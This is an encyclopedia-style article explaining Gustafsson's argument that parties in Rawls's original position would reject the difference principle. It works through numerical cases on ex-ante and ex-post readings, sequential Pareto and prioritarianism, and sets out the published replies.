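# Gustafsson's argument that Rawls's difference principle would not be chosen behind the veil of ignorance

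## Rawls's argument for the difference principle

The difference principle, a principle of distributive justice, holds that a society should arrange its economic and social life so that the worst-off are as well off as possible. The American philosopher John Rawls defended it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999) with a thought experiment. He argued that people who had to agree on the ground rules of their society without knowing who they would be in it would choose this principle over its utilitarian rivals. Economists and philosophers have disputed the claim ever since, mostly by asking what such people could rationally believe about their chances. Johan Gustafsson (2018) instead argued, in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, that they would reject the principle even on Rawls's own assumptions about what they know.

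Rawls gives priority over the difference principle to a principle that guarantees everyone equal basic liberties, which no gain in income can justify giving up. He also requires that offices and positions be open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The difference principle therefore applies mainly to income, wealth and positions of authority. Rawls illustrates it by comparing entrepreneurs with unskilled workers. The entrepreneurs' better prospects in life are just only if lowering them would make the workers even worse off, for instance because those prospects act as incentives that make the whole economy more productive.

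### The original position and the veil of ignorance

Rawls calls his imagined situation the original position. The people in it, the parties, must agree unanimously on principles for the basic institutions of their society. Each looks after his own interests and does not try to help or harm the others. The parties are also not envious, so none will accept a loss just because others would then have less as well. Rawls compares them to players who want the highest absolute score they can get, regardless of the others' scores.

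Self-interest alone would produce a quarrel, with the rich and the talented holding out for rules that suit them. So Rawls puts the parties behind a veil of ignorance. No party knows his class, his talents, his aims in life or even whether he likes taking risks. Nor does he know how rich his society is, or which generation he belongs to. He does know the general facts of economics, psychology and politics. Since he cannot tell what he will want out of life, he goes after what Rawls calls primary goods, things that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. (Rawls's critics often put numbers on well-being instead, and the examples below do the same.)

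Behind the veil, all the parties know the same things and reason alike, so they have nothing to bargain over, and one can study their agreement from the standpoint of any one of them. The question about a social contract therefore becomes a question about what a single self-interested person should choose when he does not know how things will turn out for him.

Rawls also stipulates that the parties have no probabilities about who they are, and much of the later controversy concerns this stipulation. A party cannot say that he has a one in ten chance of landing in the poorest tenth, because he has no particular facts to support the figure. Rawls has the parties discount any estimate that rests only on the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probability to every possibility in complete ignorance. He thinks the choice is too important to rest on such estimates, and that the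 parties want a decision they can defend to the descendants who will have to live with it.

Rawls does not think it matters that the original position is hypothetical. He imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the greatest average happiness in their circumstances, and that he would have agreed to maximise average happiness in the original position even at the risk of ending up a slave. Rawls accepts the form of this argument, so to answer the slaveholder he must show that the parties would reject the principle of maximising average happiness. The difference principle has to pass the same test, and if the parties would reject it, the argument from the original position fails by its own standard.

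### The maximin rule

The maximin rule is one way to choose without probabilities. A person following it chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Rawls illustrates the rule with three decisions and three possible circumstances. The first three columns of numbers are his and give gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst | Average |
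|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.3 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.3 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 |

Maximin leads to the third decision, because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the other two could lose $700 or $800. The example is rather favorable to maximin, since someone who treated the three circumstances as equally likely and maximized expected gain would make the same choice.

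The difference principle seems to follow if the parties use the maximin rule to choose a society. In any society, the worst thing that can happen to a party is to turn out to be the worst-off member. A party who follows the rule will therefore prefer the society whose worst-off member fares best.

The difference principle is different in kind from the maximin rule, though the two are easily confused because economists call the principle the maximin criterion or the maximin equity criterion. The rule is for one person choosing for his own sake under uncertainty. The principle is used to rank societies as more or less just, and someone who knows exactly who is rich and who is poor can still apply it. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called them "two very different things" and undertook to give reasons for the principle that did not depend on the rule. A person could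 consistently hold the difference principle on grounds of fairness and never use the maximin rule.

Nor did Rawls think the rule sound in general. He took over from the economist William Fellner three conditions that make it reasonable:

- The chooser has no knowledge of the probabilities, or only very insecure knowledge.
- He cares very little about what he might gain above the minimum that the rule secures for him.
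- The options he turns down have outcomes that he could hardly accept.

Rawls holds that the original position meets all three conditions to a high degree. The veil keeps the parties from knowing the probabilities. A society with equal liberties and a reasonable standard of living for its poorest gives everyone a minimum worth having. The principle of utility might in some circumstances justify serious infringements of liberty, perhaps even serfdom, for the sake of greater benefits overall, and no party would want to be one of the people harmed.

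The third condition is important to the argument, particularly against utilitarianism. It doesn't help against a rival society that protects basic liberties, guarantees a decent social minimum, and only then aims at the highest average utility. The worst-off members of that society lead tolerable lives, so there is no catastrophe for the maximin rule to guard against. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later accepted that the maximin rule alone cannot justify the difference principle, and rested his main case on reciprocity.

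### Harsanyi's objection

The maximin rule differs from its main competitor in a simple choice between two societies of two people each. In society A, both people have a well-being of 10. In society B, one has 8 and the other has 40. A party behind the veil does not know which of the two people he will be. The worst he can get is 10 in A and 8 in B, so he chooses A if he follows the maximin rule. A is also the more just society according to the difference principle.

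The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a device much like the original position before Rawls did, thought the party should reason differently. If the party has an equal chance of being either person, B is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 40 = 24 to him and A is worth 10, so he should choose B.

This generalises to any number of people. If a society has *n* members with levels of well-being *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ, and the party has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them, his expected well-being is (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is the society's average well-being. A self-interested person who reasons like this will always pick the society with the highest average, and so he arrives at average utilitarianism, which ranks societies by their average well-being. Rawls goes through this derivation himself and grants that it leads naturally to the average principle if the parties have no aversion to risk, if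 they may assume equal chances, and if one can compare different people's well-being.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, began his attack on the maximin rule with everyday cases. In one, a New Yorker can keep a tedious, badly paid job at home or take an excellent one in Chicago, but he must fly there and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, and dying is worse than having a dull job, so it forbids the flight however small the chance of a crash and however much better the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street, because a car might hit them.

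This is a persuasive case against using maximin on all occasions, but Rawls never proposed that. The first of his three conditions for using the rule fails here because the traveller knows that crashes are rare. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but he thinks this happens only when it recommends much the same thing as maximising expected utility. The two rules do agree in Rawls's table of gains and losses if we treat the circumstances as equally likely.

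Harsanyi's other argument concerns the original position itself. He argues that someone who follows the maximin rule acts as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly certain. In the example of the two societies, B is worth less than A to a party only if he puts his chance of being B's worse-off member above fifteen in sixteen, and Harsanyi sees no rational justification for assigning so high a probability. He thinks the principle of insufficient reason supports assigning equal chances, and that equal chances can also express the moral idea that everybody's interests deserve the same weight from the start.

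Rawls would not accept the translation. His parties do not assume that an enemy will assign them their places, since an absence of information, he says, is not misinformation. Harsanyi replies that they will in effect use probabilities anyway. It is a theorem of Bayesian decision theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, that anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency postulates acts as if he had assigned probabilities, whether or not he has thought of any. Apart from the question of probability, Rawls also objects that the figure of 24 adds the value of one life, judged by the aims of the person living it, to the value of another life judged by quite different aims. He doubts that this sum means anything to a chooser with aims of his own.

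Preferring A to B is also plainly odd, since B would give one person 30 more and the other only 2 less. Rawls considers a more extreme case, in which whether it is just for the better placed to receive a billion dollars depends on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that real institutions do not offer such choices. Where liberties are equal and positions are open, he expects large gains at the top to come with some improvement at the bottom. Rawls is entitled to this reply, because he lets general facts about society bear on the choice of principles, but it makes the appeal of the difference principle depend on how economies happen to work.

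### Expectations before and after a coin toss

The usual dispute is over whether the parties may use probabilities about their own identity. Gustafsson grants Rawls that they may not, but argues that there are still cases in which it is clear to the parties that adopting the difference principle is in none of their individual interests. Following his argument requires a few terms for ordinary chance, such as the chance involved in a coin toss.

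Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether Ann gets a well-being of 10 and Ben gets 0, or the reverse. Ann's prospect is what the toss offers her before the coin lands, which is an even chance of 10 or 0. Her expectation is the probability-weighted average of her well-being in that prospect, ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Ben's expectation is also 5.

Judging the toss ex ante means looking at what people face before the coin lands, when Ann and Ben are equals. Judging it ex post means looking at how they fare afterwards, when one has 10 and the other has nothing. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) uses this distinction to contrast Harsanyi with Rawls. Equal chances of every position treat people equally ex ante but don't protect against extreme inequality ex post, whereas maximising the minimum guards against extreme deprivation ex post. Rawls's own wording is less definite. He ranks arrangements by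 the "expectations" of representative members of social classes, meaning the life prospects attached to a position such as unskilled worker. This leaves open whether the worst-off are the people with the lowest expectation or the people who end up with the least.

Suppose Ann and Ben could instead each get 4 for certain. Both have a higher expectation from the toss, 5 rather than 4. The principle of ex-ante Pareto rules out the certain 4, because it holds that an option should not be chosen if another available option gives everyone a higher expectation. The principle assumes that expectations correctly measure what a prospect is worth to someone who knows the odds. Rawls does not quite commit to this assumption, though he does, offhand, call choosing by expected gain "the most natural rule of choice".

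A party behind the veil can follow this reasoning using only the coin's probabilities, without assigning a probability to being Ann or Ben. Whether he is Ann or Ben, the toss gives him an expectation of 5 instead of a certain 4.

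## Gustafsson's objection

Gustafsson argued against both the ex-ante and the ex-post reading of the difference principle. In *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, a critical reply, Chung (2021) says that Gustafsson derives counterintuitive results from "a few contrived examples". The examples are meant to be cases where everyone would do better if society did not follow the principle. A party who sees this knows the principle is against his interests, whoever he turns out to be. The argument is therefore what Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, call an internal critique, although they think it begs the question in favour of utilitarianism. The numbers in the cases below are illustrative, not Gustafsson's own.

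### The ex-post version

The ex-post difference principle applies to whoever is worst off in each final outcome. Suppose a society of two people, Alice and Bob, must choose between two policies. Safe gives each of them a well-being of 1. Risky gives 3 to one of them, chosen by a fair coin flip, and 0 to the other. In each pair below, Alice's well-being comes first.

| | Heads | Tails | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation |
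|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Risky leaves someone with 0 however the coin lands, whereas nobody gets less than 1 under Safe. A society that follows the ex-post principle must therefore choose Safe, which violates ex-ante Pareto because Alice and Bob both have a higher expectation from Risky.

As with Ann and Ben's coin toss, a party does not need to know his probability of being Alice. If that probability is *p*, Risky is worth 1.5*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) to him, which is 1.5 for every value of *p*. In Harsanyi's choice between two societies, the unknown probability did not cancel out, so anyone who recommended the unequal society had to assume something about it. No such assumption is needed here, so Rawls's ban on such probabilities does not protect him from the objection. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil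 of Ignorance*, makes the same point about a different theory. If a party knows that an option gives every person a worse prospect, he knows that it is worse for him, since he must be one of them.

A party who also applied the maximin rule to the coin would choose Safe, because the worst outcome under Risky is 0. But Rawls recommended the rule for people who do not know the probabilities, and the parties know the odds of a fair coin. The case also does not require an outcome that nobody could accept. If we add 100 to every number in the table, all the comparisons stay the same, and the worst outcome may then be a comfortable life.

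A better defence is that the parties might be cautious about well-being itself. Nebel's paper discusses Lara Buchak's theory that a rational person may give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. Nebel's illustrative weights are three quarters on the worse outcome and one quarter on the better. With these weights, Risky is worth only 0.75 to Alice and to Bob, so both would prefer Safe. The case therefore assumes that the value of a gamble to someone is its expected well-being, but this assumption matters less than it may seem to. If the prize rises from 3 to 5, Risky is worth 1.25 even to this cautious person, yet the ex-post principle still requires Safe, as it would if the prize were a million. Only someone who gives no weight to the better outcome of a fair toss would always agree with the principle.

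### The ex-ante version

An obvious repair is to apply the difference principle to expectations. The ex-ante difference principle prefers the option whose lowest expectation is highest, so it favours Risky, where the lowest expectation is 1.5, over Safe, where it is 1. It cannot violate ex-ante Pareto in a single choice, because if everyone's expectation is higher in one option, the lowest expectation is higher too.

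This version also fits Rawls's parties rather well. An appendix to *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (Gustafsson and Mogensen 2025) mentions a rule for people whose evidence leaves many probability assignments open. They work out each option's expected value under every open assignment, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose a party treats every possible chance of being Alice as open, but is sure that the coin is fair. An option's expected value to him is then a weighted average of Alice's expectation and Bob's, and it is lowest when all the weight falls on the person with the lower expectation. He will therefore rank options exactly as the ex-ante difference principle does.

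Gustafsson's objection concerns cases where one choice follows another. At point 1, before a fair coin toss, society can go up or down. If it goes down, Alice and Bob get (9, 3) on heads and (3, 9) on tails. If it goes up, they get (4, 10) on tails, and on heads society reaches point 2, where it chooses between (6, 6) and (10, 4). A plan specifies what to choose at each choice point that may be reached, and there are three plans in this case.

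| Plan | Heads | Tails | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 9, 3 | 3, 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Up, then (6, 6) | 6, 6 | 4, 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Up, then (10, 4) | 10, 4 | 4, 10 | 7 | 7 |

When society reaches point 2, the coin has already landed, so no uncertainty remains. The worst-off person would get 6 from (6, 6) and 4 from the other option, so the difference principle requires (6, 6) on either reading. A society that foresees this at point 1 knows that if it goes up, it will then choose (6, 6). The lowest expectation from going up is therefore 5, compared with 6 from going down, so society goes down.

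Alice then gets 9 or 3, depending on the coin, whereas "up, then (10, 4)" would have given her 10 or 4. Bob gets 3 or 9 instead of 4 or 10. Each of them loses a point of well-being however the coin lands.

A Pareto principle for single choices does not rule this out, since neither choice violates it when taken separately. Gustafsson therefore applies Pareto principles to plans. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson 2021), a later paper on a related view, rules out a plan if some other feasible plan gives everyone a higher expectation. The 2025 paper has a weaker condition, which rules out a plan only if the same people would exist under another available plan and all of them would be better off however the chance events turn out. The 2025 paper notes that the 2018 article contains a similar principle. The society that goes down at point 1 violates both conditions.

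The condition about every state of nature is very hard for a party to reject. He may be Alice or Bob, and the coin may land either way. In all four possibilities, he does better by one point if society carries out the plan "up, then (10, 4)" than if it goes down. He needs no view about who he is, the odds of the coin, or how cautious to be. Chung (2022) argues in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* that instrumental rationality alone requires a person to choose an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better. Even the maximin rule favours the plan if a party applies it to the coin as well as to his identity, because the worst he can get is 4 under the plan and 3 if society goes down. Applying maximin to both was a way out, though a poor one, in the case of Safe and Risky, but there is no way out here.

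One could object that the better plan was never available, since a society committed to the difference principle will not choose (10, 4) when it gets to point 2. Gustafsson answers the parallel objection in the 2021 paper by arguing that the plan fails only because of the agent's decision rule, which is the thing being assessed. This seems right, particularly in the original position. The parties are deciding which principle their society will follow, and Rawls has them assume that everyone will comply with it. They can therefore see that their society will go down if they adopt the ex-ante difference principle, whereas it could go up and take (10, 4) under some other principle.

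Another way to avoid the problem is for society not to look ahead. It might go up at point 1 because "up, then (10, 4)" is the best plan by its own standard, and then switch to (6, 6) at point 2. The expectations are then 5 for Alice and 8 for Bob. That is bad for Alice, but no other plan is better for both of them, so the shortsighted society does not violate a Pareto principle.

This reply also fails in a case from the 2021 paper, where the coin is tossed before society chooses. With the numbers from Safe and Risky, society chooses between (1, 1) and (3, 0) if the coin lands heads, and between (1, 1) and (0, 3) if it lands tails. Society makes only one choice, under certainty, so looking ahead doesn't help. The difference principle requires (1, 1) either way, which gives Alice and Bob each an expectation of 1 before the toss. A plan to choose the unequal outcome either way would have given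 each an expectation of 1.5. The ex-ante version was supposed to avoid this result, but it does so only if society has to choose before the coin lands. This case again measures prospects by their expectations, which the two-point case doesn't do when it compares the final results, but together the two cases make the ex-ante version hard to defend.

### Judging every choice from one earlier point

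Both cases assume that society makes its later choice without regard to what might have happened had the coin landed differently. The resolute ex-ante difference principle drops this assumption. It compares people's expectations under each plan at one fixed earlier point and requires society to stick to the best plan. If that point is point 1, the plan with the highest minimum expectation is "up, then (10, 4)", so a resolute society goes up and, if the coin lands heads, takes (10, 4). Nobody loses in the way Alice and Bob did before.

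In 2018, Gustafsson objected that the resolute version's choice of point 1 as the fixed point looks arbitrary, and the 2021 paper explains the objection. Where a decision tree begins depends on how someone has drawn it, and one can always draw a larger tree that starts further back.

Moving the fixed point earlier can change what society should do. Suppose another fair toss took place before point 1, and that if it had gone the other way, Alice would have got 20 and Bob 2, with no further choices. If the fixed point is before this toss, Bob has the lowest expectation under every plan. His expectation is highest under "up, then (6, 6)", at ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5, compared with 4.5 under "up, then (10, 4)" and 4 from going down. So a resolute society must now choose (6, 6) at point 2 because of what Alice and Bob would have got if the earlier toss had gone the other way, even though their options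 at point 2 are the same as before.

The 2021 paper considers less arbitrary points in time from which to calculate people's expectations. One candidate is the first choice that an agent ever faces. But if different people make the later choices, each of them will start from a different point, and together they can still make everyone worse off. The beginning of time would be the same point for everyone, but some of us might never have been born. It is doubtful whether a person has any level of well-being in a history in which he never exists, and so doubtful whether he had an expectation at the beginning of time.

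A defender of Rawls might say that the original position is itself the natural fixed point. I—

so a party might put it—agreed to these terms before any coin landed, and society should keep to what looked best from there. But the original position is not a moment in the history of a society. The parties do not even know which generation they belong to, so it is unclear which chance events count as still to come.

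A further objection in the 2021 paper applies to the difference principle as well as to prioritarianism. At point 2, everyone knows how the coin landed. Society can give Bob 6 or leave him with 4 so that Alice gets 10, and the resolute version requires it to leave him with 4. Society then knowingly passes over the worse-off person, whereas a theory is not at fault if it sometimes helps the better-off through bad luck. One could reply that priority for the worse-off concerns only expectations at the fixed point. Gustafsson answers that there seems to be no good reason to care, after the toss, about expectations people had before they knew the result.

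The same answer does not defeat Sequential Pareto. It also concerns expectations at an earlier point, but it applies at that point, before the toss, when people can see that a principle will lower everyone's expectation.

The two objections to the resolute version cast doubt on whether anyone concerned about the worst-off would still want the principle in this form, and on whether there is a definite principle to adopt before someone specifies the fixed point. Neither objection shows that the resolute version is against a party's interests. In the two-point case, it gives both people an expectation of 7, the best that either can have without the other having less. Gustafsson has a stronger argument against the ex-post version and the ordinary ex-ante version, which is that the parties themselves would lose.

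### The same problem for prioritarianism

The 2021 paper suggests that the trouble with the difference principle is not due to the absolute priority it gives the worst-off. The paper argues against prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, but without absolute priority for anyone. A prioritarian first applies a function *f* to each person's well-being and then adds up the results. The function always rises, but ever more slowly, so that a gain from 1 to 2 counts for more than a gain from 10 to 11.

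When outcomes are uncertain, prioritarianism also has two versions. Ex-post prioritarianism applies *f* to each person's well-being in each final outcome, adds the results for that outcome, and then takes the probability-weighted average of the totals. Ex-ante prioritarianism calculates each person's expected well-being, applies *f* to it, and then adds the results across people.

In one example, *f* is the square root and Alice is the only person affected. She can have 4 for certain, or an even chance of 9 and 0. On the ex-post version, the certain option scores √4 = 2 and the gamble scores ½ × √9 + ½ × √0 = 1.5, so Alice must get the certain 4. Yet her expectation from the gamble is higher, at 4.5, and no one else benefits from her giving it up.

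Ex-ante prioritarianism favours the gamble, but it fails when the coin lands before society chooses. Suppose the options are (4, 4) or (9, 0) on heads, and (4, 4) or (0, 9) on tails. The outcomes are now certain, so (4, 4) scores 2 + 2 = 4 and either alternative scores 3 + 0 = 3. Society therefore chooses (4, 4) both times. Before the toss, this gives each person an expectation of 4, whereas always choosing the unequal option would have given each 4.5.

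Gustafsson shows that the same thing happens with every function of the required shape, not only the square root. Because *f* rises ever more slowly, a loss from any given level counts for more than an equal gain. The loss still counts for more if the gain is very slightly larger. A prioritarian will therefore turn down an even chance of that loss or that larger gain, although the gamble raises the person's expectation.

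A milder priority for the worse-off would therefore not rescue Rawls's approach from this kind of case. Utilitarianism avoids it when the population is fixed, because the average of people's expectations always equals the expected average, as Nebel points out. In the two-point case, an average utilitarian chooses (10, 4) at point 2, because its average is 7 and the alternative's is 6, and goes up at point 1 for the same reason. The utilitarian therefore keeps to the plan without needing a fixed earlier point.

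### What the parties might choose instead

The parties might instead turn to average utilitarianism, a version of which Gustafsson and Mogensen defend. They write about justice between generations, where a society's principles affect who will ever exist. If the parties think their choice brings later generations into existence, they can infer that they belong to the first generation, and they will choose to save nothing. Gustafsson and Mogensen avoid this by having the parties treat their agreement as evidence of which principles govern their society, not as the cause. Agreeing to a principle of saving is then good news for a party, because it is evidence that earlier generations have saved for him.

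They also assume that the parties maximise expected utility, with definite probabilities. This still leaves open what chance a party has of belonging to a generation that may never exist. In one of their cases, not saving gives a single generation 5. Saving gives the first generation 1 and creates an even chance of a second generation with 13. Gustafsson and Mogensen consider three ways to value saving:

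- Average each generation's expectation on the condition that it exists. Saving is then worth (1 + 13)/2 = 7.
- Treat the three positions that a party might occupy as equally likely, which makes saving worth (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5.
- Average well-being within each final outcome, and then take the expectation of those averages. This gives (7 + 1)/2 = 4.

Depending on the method, saving is better than not saving, equally good, or worse. To decide between the methods, Gustafsson and Mogensen use sequential Pareto again. In a case much like the two-point case above, the method of conditional expectations leads the first generation to choose a plan that gives it 2 or 10, depending on a chance event, when another plan would have given it 3 or 11. No second generation exists under either plan, so there is nobody else to consider. The method of equally likely positions fails in a similar case, where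 it leads to a choice of 1 or 17 over 2 or 18. This leaves the expected average, which is ex-post average utilitarianism, and they conclude that it is the only plausible choice of the three.

Gustafsson and Mogensen give a case in which ex post average utilitarianism lowers each generation's expectation, conditional on that generation's existing. They reply that the parties need not mind, since their choice also changes how likely they are to belong to each generation. *Ex post average utilitarianism can be worse for all affected* (2023) defends the claim in its title and adds the standard objection that the view can favour adding people with negative well-being over people with positive well-being. Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that such ethical objections cannot sway self-interested parties behind a veil, though they allow that the objections may count against choosing principles from behind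 a veil at all.

The 2018 objection does not depend on the further argument for ex-post average utilitarianism. That argument assumes the parties have the definite probabilities that Rawls denies them, but a party can reject the difference principle without any probabilities about who he is and without knowing what to adopt instead. A Rawlsian who rejects everything in the 2025 paper still has to explain why a party should agree to a principle that leaves him with 9 or 3 when he could have had 10 or 4.

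## The replies and the points in dispute

Two papers in *The Journal of Philosophy*, which also published Gustafsson's article, defend Rawls. Motchoulski and Smolenski conclude that the difference principle does follow from the conditions of the original position when these are modeled correctly. Chung makes the narrower claim that Gustafsson's arguments do not show that the parties would reject it. Gustafsson does not appear to have answered either reply directly. Gustafsson and Mogensen cited neither when they returned to Pareto principles for plans in 2025.

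### Impartiality and contrived cases

Motchoulski and Smolenski argue that the original position is designed to put impartiality above rationality, and that Gustafsson's cases ignore the resulting constraints of fairness. Rawls gives this reply some support when he writes, in a remark Gustafsson and Mogensen quote, that the aim in defining the original position is to "get the desired solution". If the original position exists to express an idea of fairness, then a proof that self-interested people would choose a different principle may only show that someone has described the original position wrongly.

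However, it is hard to see which constraint the two-point case violates. Whether society goes down or carries out "up, then (10, 4)", Alice faces the same two possible results as Bob, one on heads and the other on tails, so a party who prefers the second plan cannot be favouring himself. A constraint that overrules his preference must therefore go beyond impartiality and prevent the parties from agreeing to something better for all of them. One could build such a constraint into the original position, but Rawls could then no longer tell someone who dislikes the difference principle that he would have agreed to it for his own sake.

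The parties have no moral intuitions, so Gustafsson's examples have to be about their interests. It still matters whether the examples are contrived, as Chung calls them, because the parties adopt one principle for all the choices their society will face. A principle that leaves everyone a point worse off in some rare situation may still be in everyone's interest if it does well in other situations. To show that the parties would reject it, one needs an alternative that avoids the loss and is no worse elsewhere.

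One such alternative is to follow the difference principle except where this would lead to a result that another plan improves on for everyone, whatever happens. The parties would have no reason to prefer the original principle to this amended one. Rawls has them choose from a short list of familiar conceptions of justice that does not include the amended principle, so a defender could insist that they would still choose the difference principle. But they would then choose it only because the list leaves out the amended version.

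### Known chances

The case of Safe and Risky assumes that the parties may use the odds of a fair coin. A party who instead treats the coin as he treats his own identity, and looks only at the worst that could happen, will support a worst-case version of the ex-post difference principle. This version compares options by the worst result that anyone could get, so it requires Safe.

In the two-point case, the worst-case version tells society to go up, because going down leaves someone with 3, while going up and then choosing (6, 6) leaves nobody with less than 4. A society that follows this version and looks ahead can never end up with a plan that another available plan beats for everyone in every eventuality. Its plan's worst possible result is at least as good as that of any other available plan, and a plan that gave everyone more in every eventuality would have a better worst result. The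 two-point case is therefore no objection to this version, and the argument against it depends on whether the parties may use the coin's odds.

Adding two policies to Safe and Risky shows a drawback of the worst-case version. Fixed always gives Alice 3 and Bob 0. Shared gives each of them 3 on heads and 0 on tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Lowest expectation | Expected level of the worst-off | Worst possible result |
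|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A party who knows neither which person he is nor how the coin will land faces four possibilities under each policy. Under Fixed, Risky and Shared, two of them are worth 3 to him and two are worth 0. If his choice depends only on what he might get, and not on how the possibilities are labelled, he has to treat these three policies alike when he compares them with Safe. Yet Fixed is certain to give Alice 3 and Bob 0, Risky gives each an equal chance of being the one who gets 3, and Shared ensures that both get the same amount.

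This rests on a general theorem about choice under ignorance. The theorem applies to any party who cares only about his own payoffs, ignores the labels of the possibilities, and would choose the same way if every possibility were duplicated. Such a party can support a rule for society if and only if two kinds of swap never change how the rule ranks the options. One exchanges different people's payoffs within a state of the world, such as heads, and the other exchanges a single person's payoffs between states. Each swap must apply to every option in the same way. The worst-case version passes this test, and so does average utilitarianism with equal odds. The ex-ante difference principle fails because it ranks Safe above Fixed but Risky above Safe. A version of the ex-post principle that ranks options by the expected level of the worst-off also fails, because it ranks Safe above Risky but Shared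 above Safe.

A Rawlsian can avoid the theorem by letting the party assign probabilities to the coin toss but not to his identity. This is closer to what Rawls stipulated. But such a party knows that Risky has an expected value of 1.5 for him whoever he is, so he will want it. Gustafsson and Mogensen note that the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value reduces to the maximin rule for someone whose beliefs are spread as widely as possible over every state. A party who knows that the coin is fair does not have such beliefs.

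Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that parties who are ambiguity averse, meaning that they dislike unknown odds, would support a form of egalitarianism. In Gustafsson's cases, though, this dislike counts against the difference principle. Risky is worth the same to a party whatever his chance of being Alice, so the unknown odds don't affect its value. In the two-point case, "up, then (10, 4)" is worth 7 whoever he is, whereas "up, then (6, 6)" is worth 5 or 8 depending on a chance he doesn't know.

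### Gains to one person and losses to another

Motchoulski and Smolenski also argue that Gustafsson's cases beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that individual rationality carries over to collective choice. Rawls had a similar complaint about utilitarians. One person may sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but utilitarians reason the same way about a whole society, where the loss and the gain go to different people.

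At first sight, choosing between Safe and Risky doesn't require anyone to add Alice's well-being to Bob's, or even to compare the two. Alice weighs her own chance of gaining 2 against her own chance of losing 1, and Bob does the same. Harsanyi's choice between two societies is different, because there one person's large gain has to outweigh another's small loss.

Still, if society chooses Risky, Alice and Bob know that one of them will end up with 0 instead of 1, whereas someone who gambles alone never knows in advance that there will be a loser. Motchoulski and Smolenski could therefore say that a gamble may be rational for each person separately without being a reasonable choice for both together, and that anyone who denies this already treats the winner's gain as compensation for the loser's loss. That is a respectable moral defence of the ex-post principle, but it is weaker as an account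 of what the parties would choose, since Rawls describes them as taking no interest in one another. A party cares about the loser only because he might be the loser, and his expectation of 1.5 already includes that risk.

The argument fails in the two-point case. Whoever is lucky gets 10 instead of 9, and whoever is unlucky gets 4 instead of 3, so there is no loser to compensate. At point 2, taken by itself, choosing (10, 4) does give Alice 4 more and Bob 2 less, but the objection compares whole plans and doesn't rely on summing gains and losses. It doesn't presuppose utilitarianism either, because the worst-case version and the resolute ex-ante version also avoid the dominated plan.

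### Single gambles and basic institutions

A Rawlsian might reply that the difference principle is meant for the basic institutions of an economy, not for coin tosses. Rawls's least advantaged are a social class, which he first defined as either unskilled workers or people with less than about half the median income. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted legislators to apply the principle when they design the economy, and did not want it in the constitution, where courts could enforce it.

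The point has some force against Safe and Risky. Suppose Alice and Bob face the same choice a hundred times in their lives, with a new toss each time, and their well-being adds up. Safe gives each of them 100. If society always chooses Risky, each can expect 150, and the chance that either ends up below 100 is less than one in a thousand. The one who does worse can expect about 138. So if society applies the ex-post principle to whole lives and judges by the expected level of the worst-off, it will choose Risky every time. The worst-case version still requires Safe, since one person might lose every toss. Many ordinary risks even out like this, but a depression or the collapse of an industry may not, because it happens once and hits the same people hard.

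Repetition doesn't help in the two-point case. If society faces it a hundred times and goes down each time, Alice and Bob each lose a hundred points.

The case can also arise for institutions. Let Alice and Bob stand for the workers of two regions, and suppose a government must decide whether to open the country to a new kind of trade before anyone knows which region will benefit. If one region benefits, a later legislature will be able to share out the gains, but only by shrinking them. If the other benefits, redistribution will be impossible. A government that expects the legislature to equalise may keep the country closed, and both regions may lose as a result. In Rawls's own account of how to apply the principles, legislators use the difference principle after they have learned the relevant facts about their society, so it is normal for the principle to guide choices made after some uncertainty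 has been resolved. Rawls could still fairly ask for evidence that real economies offer the particular payoffs of the two-point case.

Rawls's later defence appeals to reciprocity instead of the maximin rule. It is aimed mainly at restricted utility, his name for the rival principle that maximises average utility once basic liberties and a social minimum are secure. In an economy that becomes steadily more productive as it allows more inequality, both the better-off and the worse-off gain up to some point, after which the better-off gain only at the expense of the worse-off. The difference principle permits no further inequality beyond that point, while restricted utility may permit more as long as nobody falls below the minimum.

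The parties are not moved by fairness as such, so Rawls must show that reciprocity is in their interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, they care about their self-respect, the stability of their society, and whether they could live with the agreement if they turned out to be poor. Rawls predicted that restricted utility would produce a discouraged underclass that no longer takes part in politics. People would also keep arguing about how high the minimum should be, whereas the difference principle gives a definite answer.

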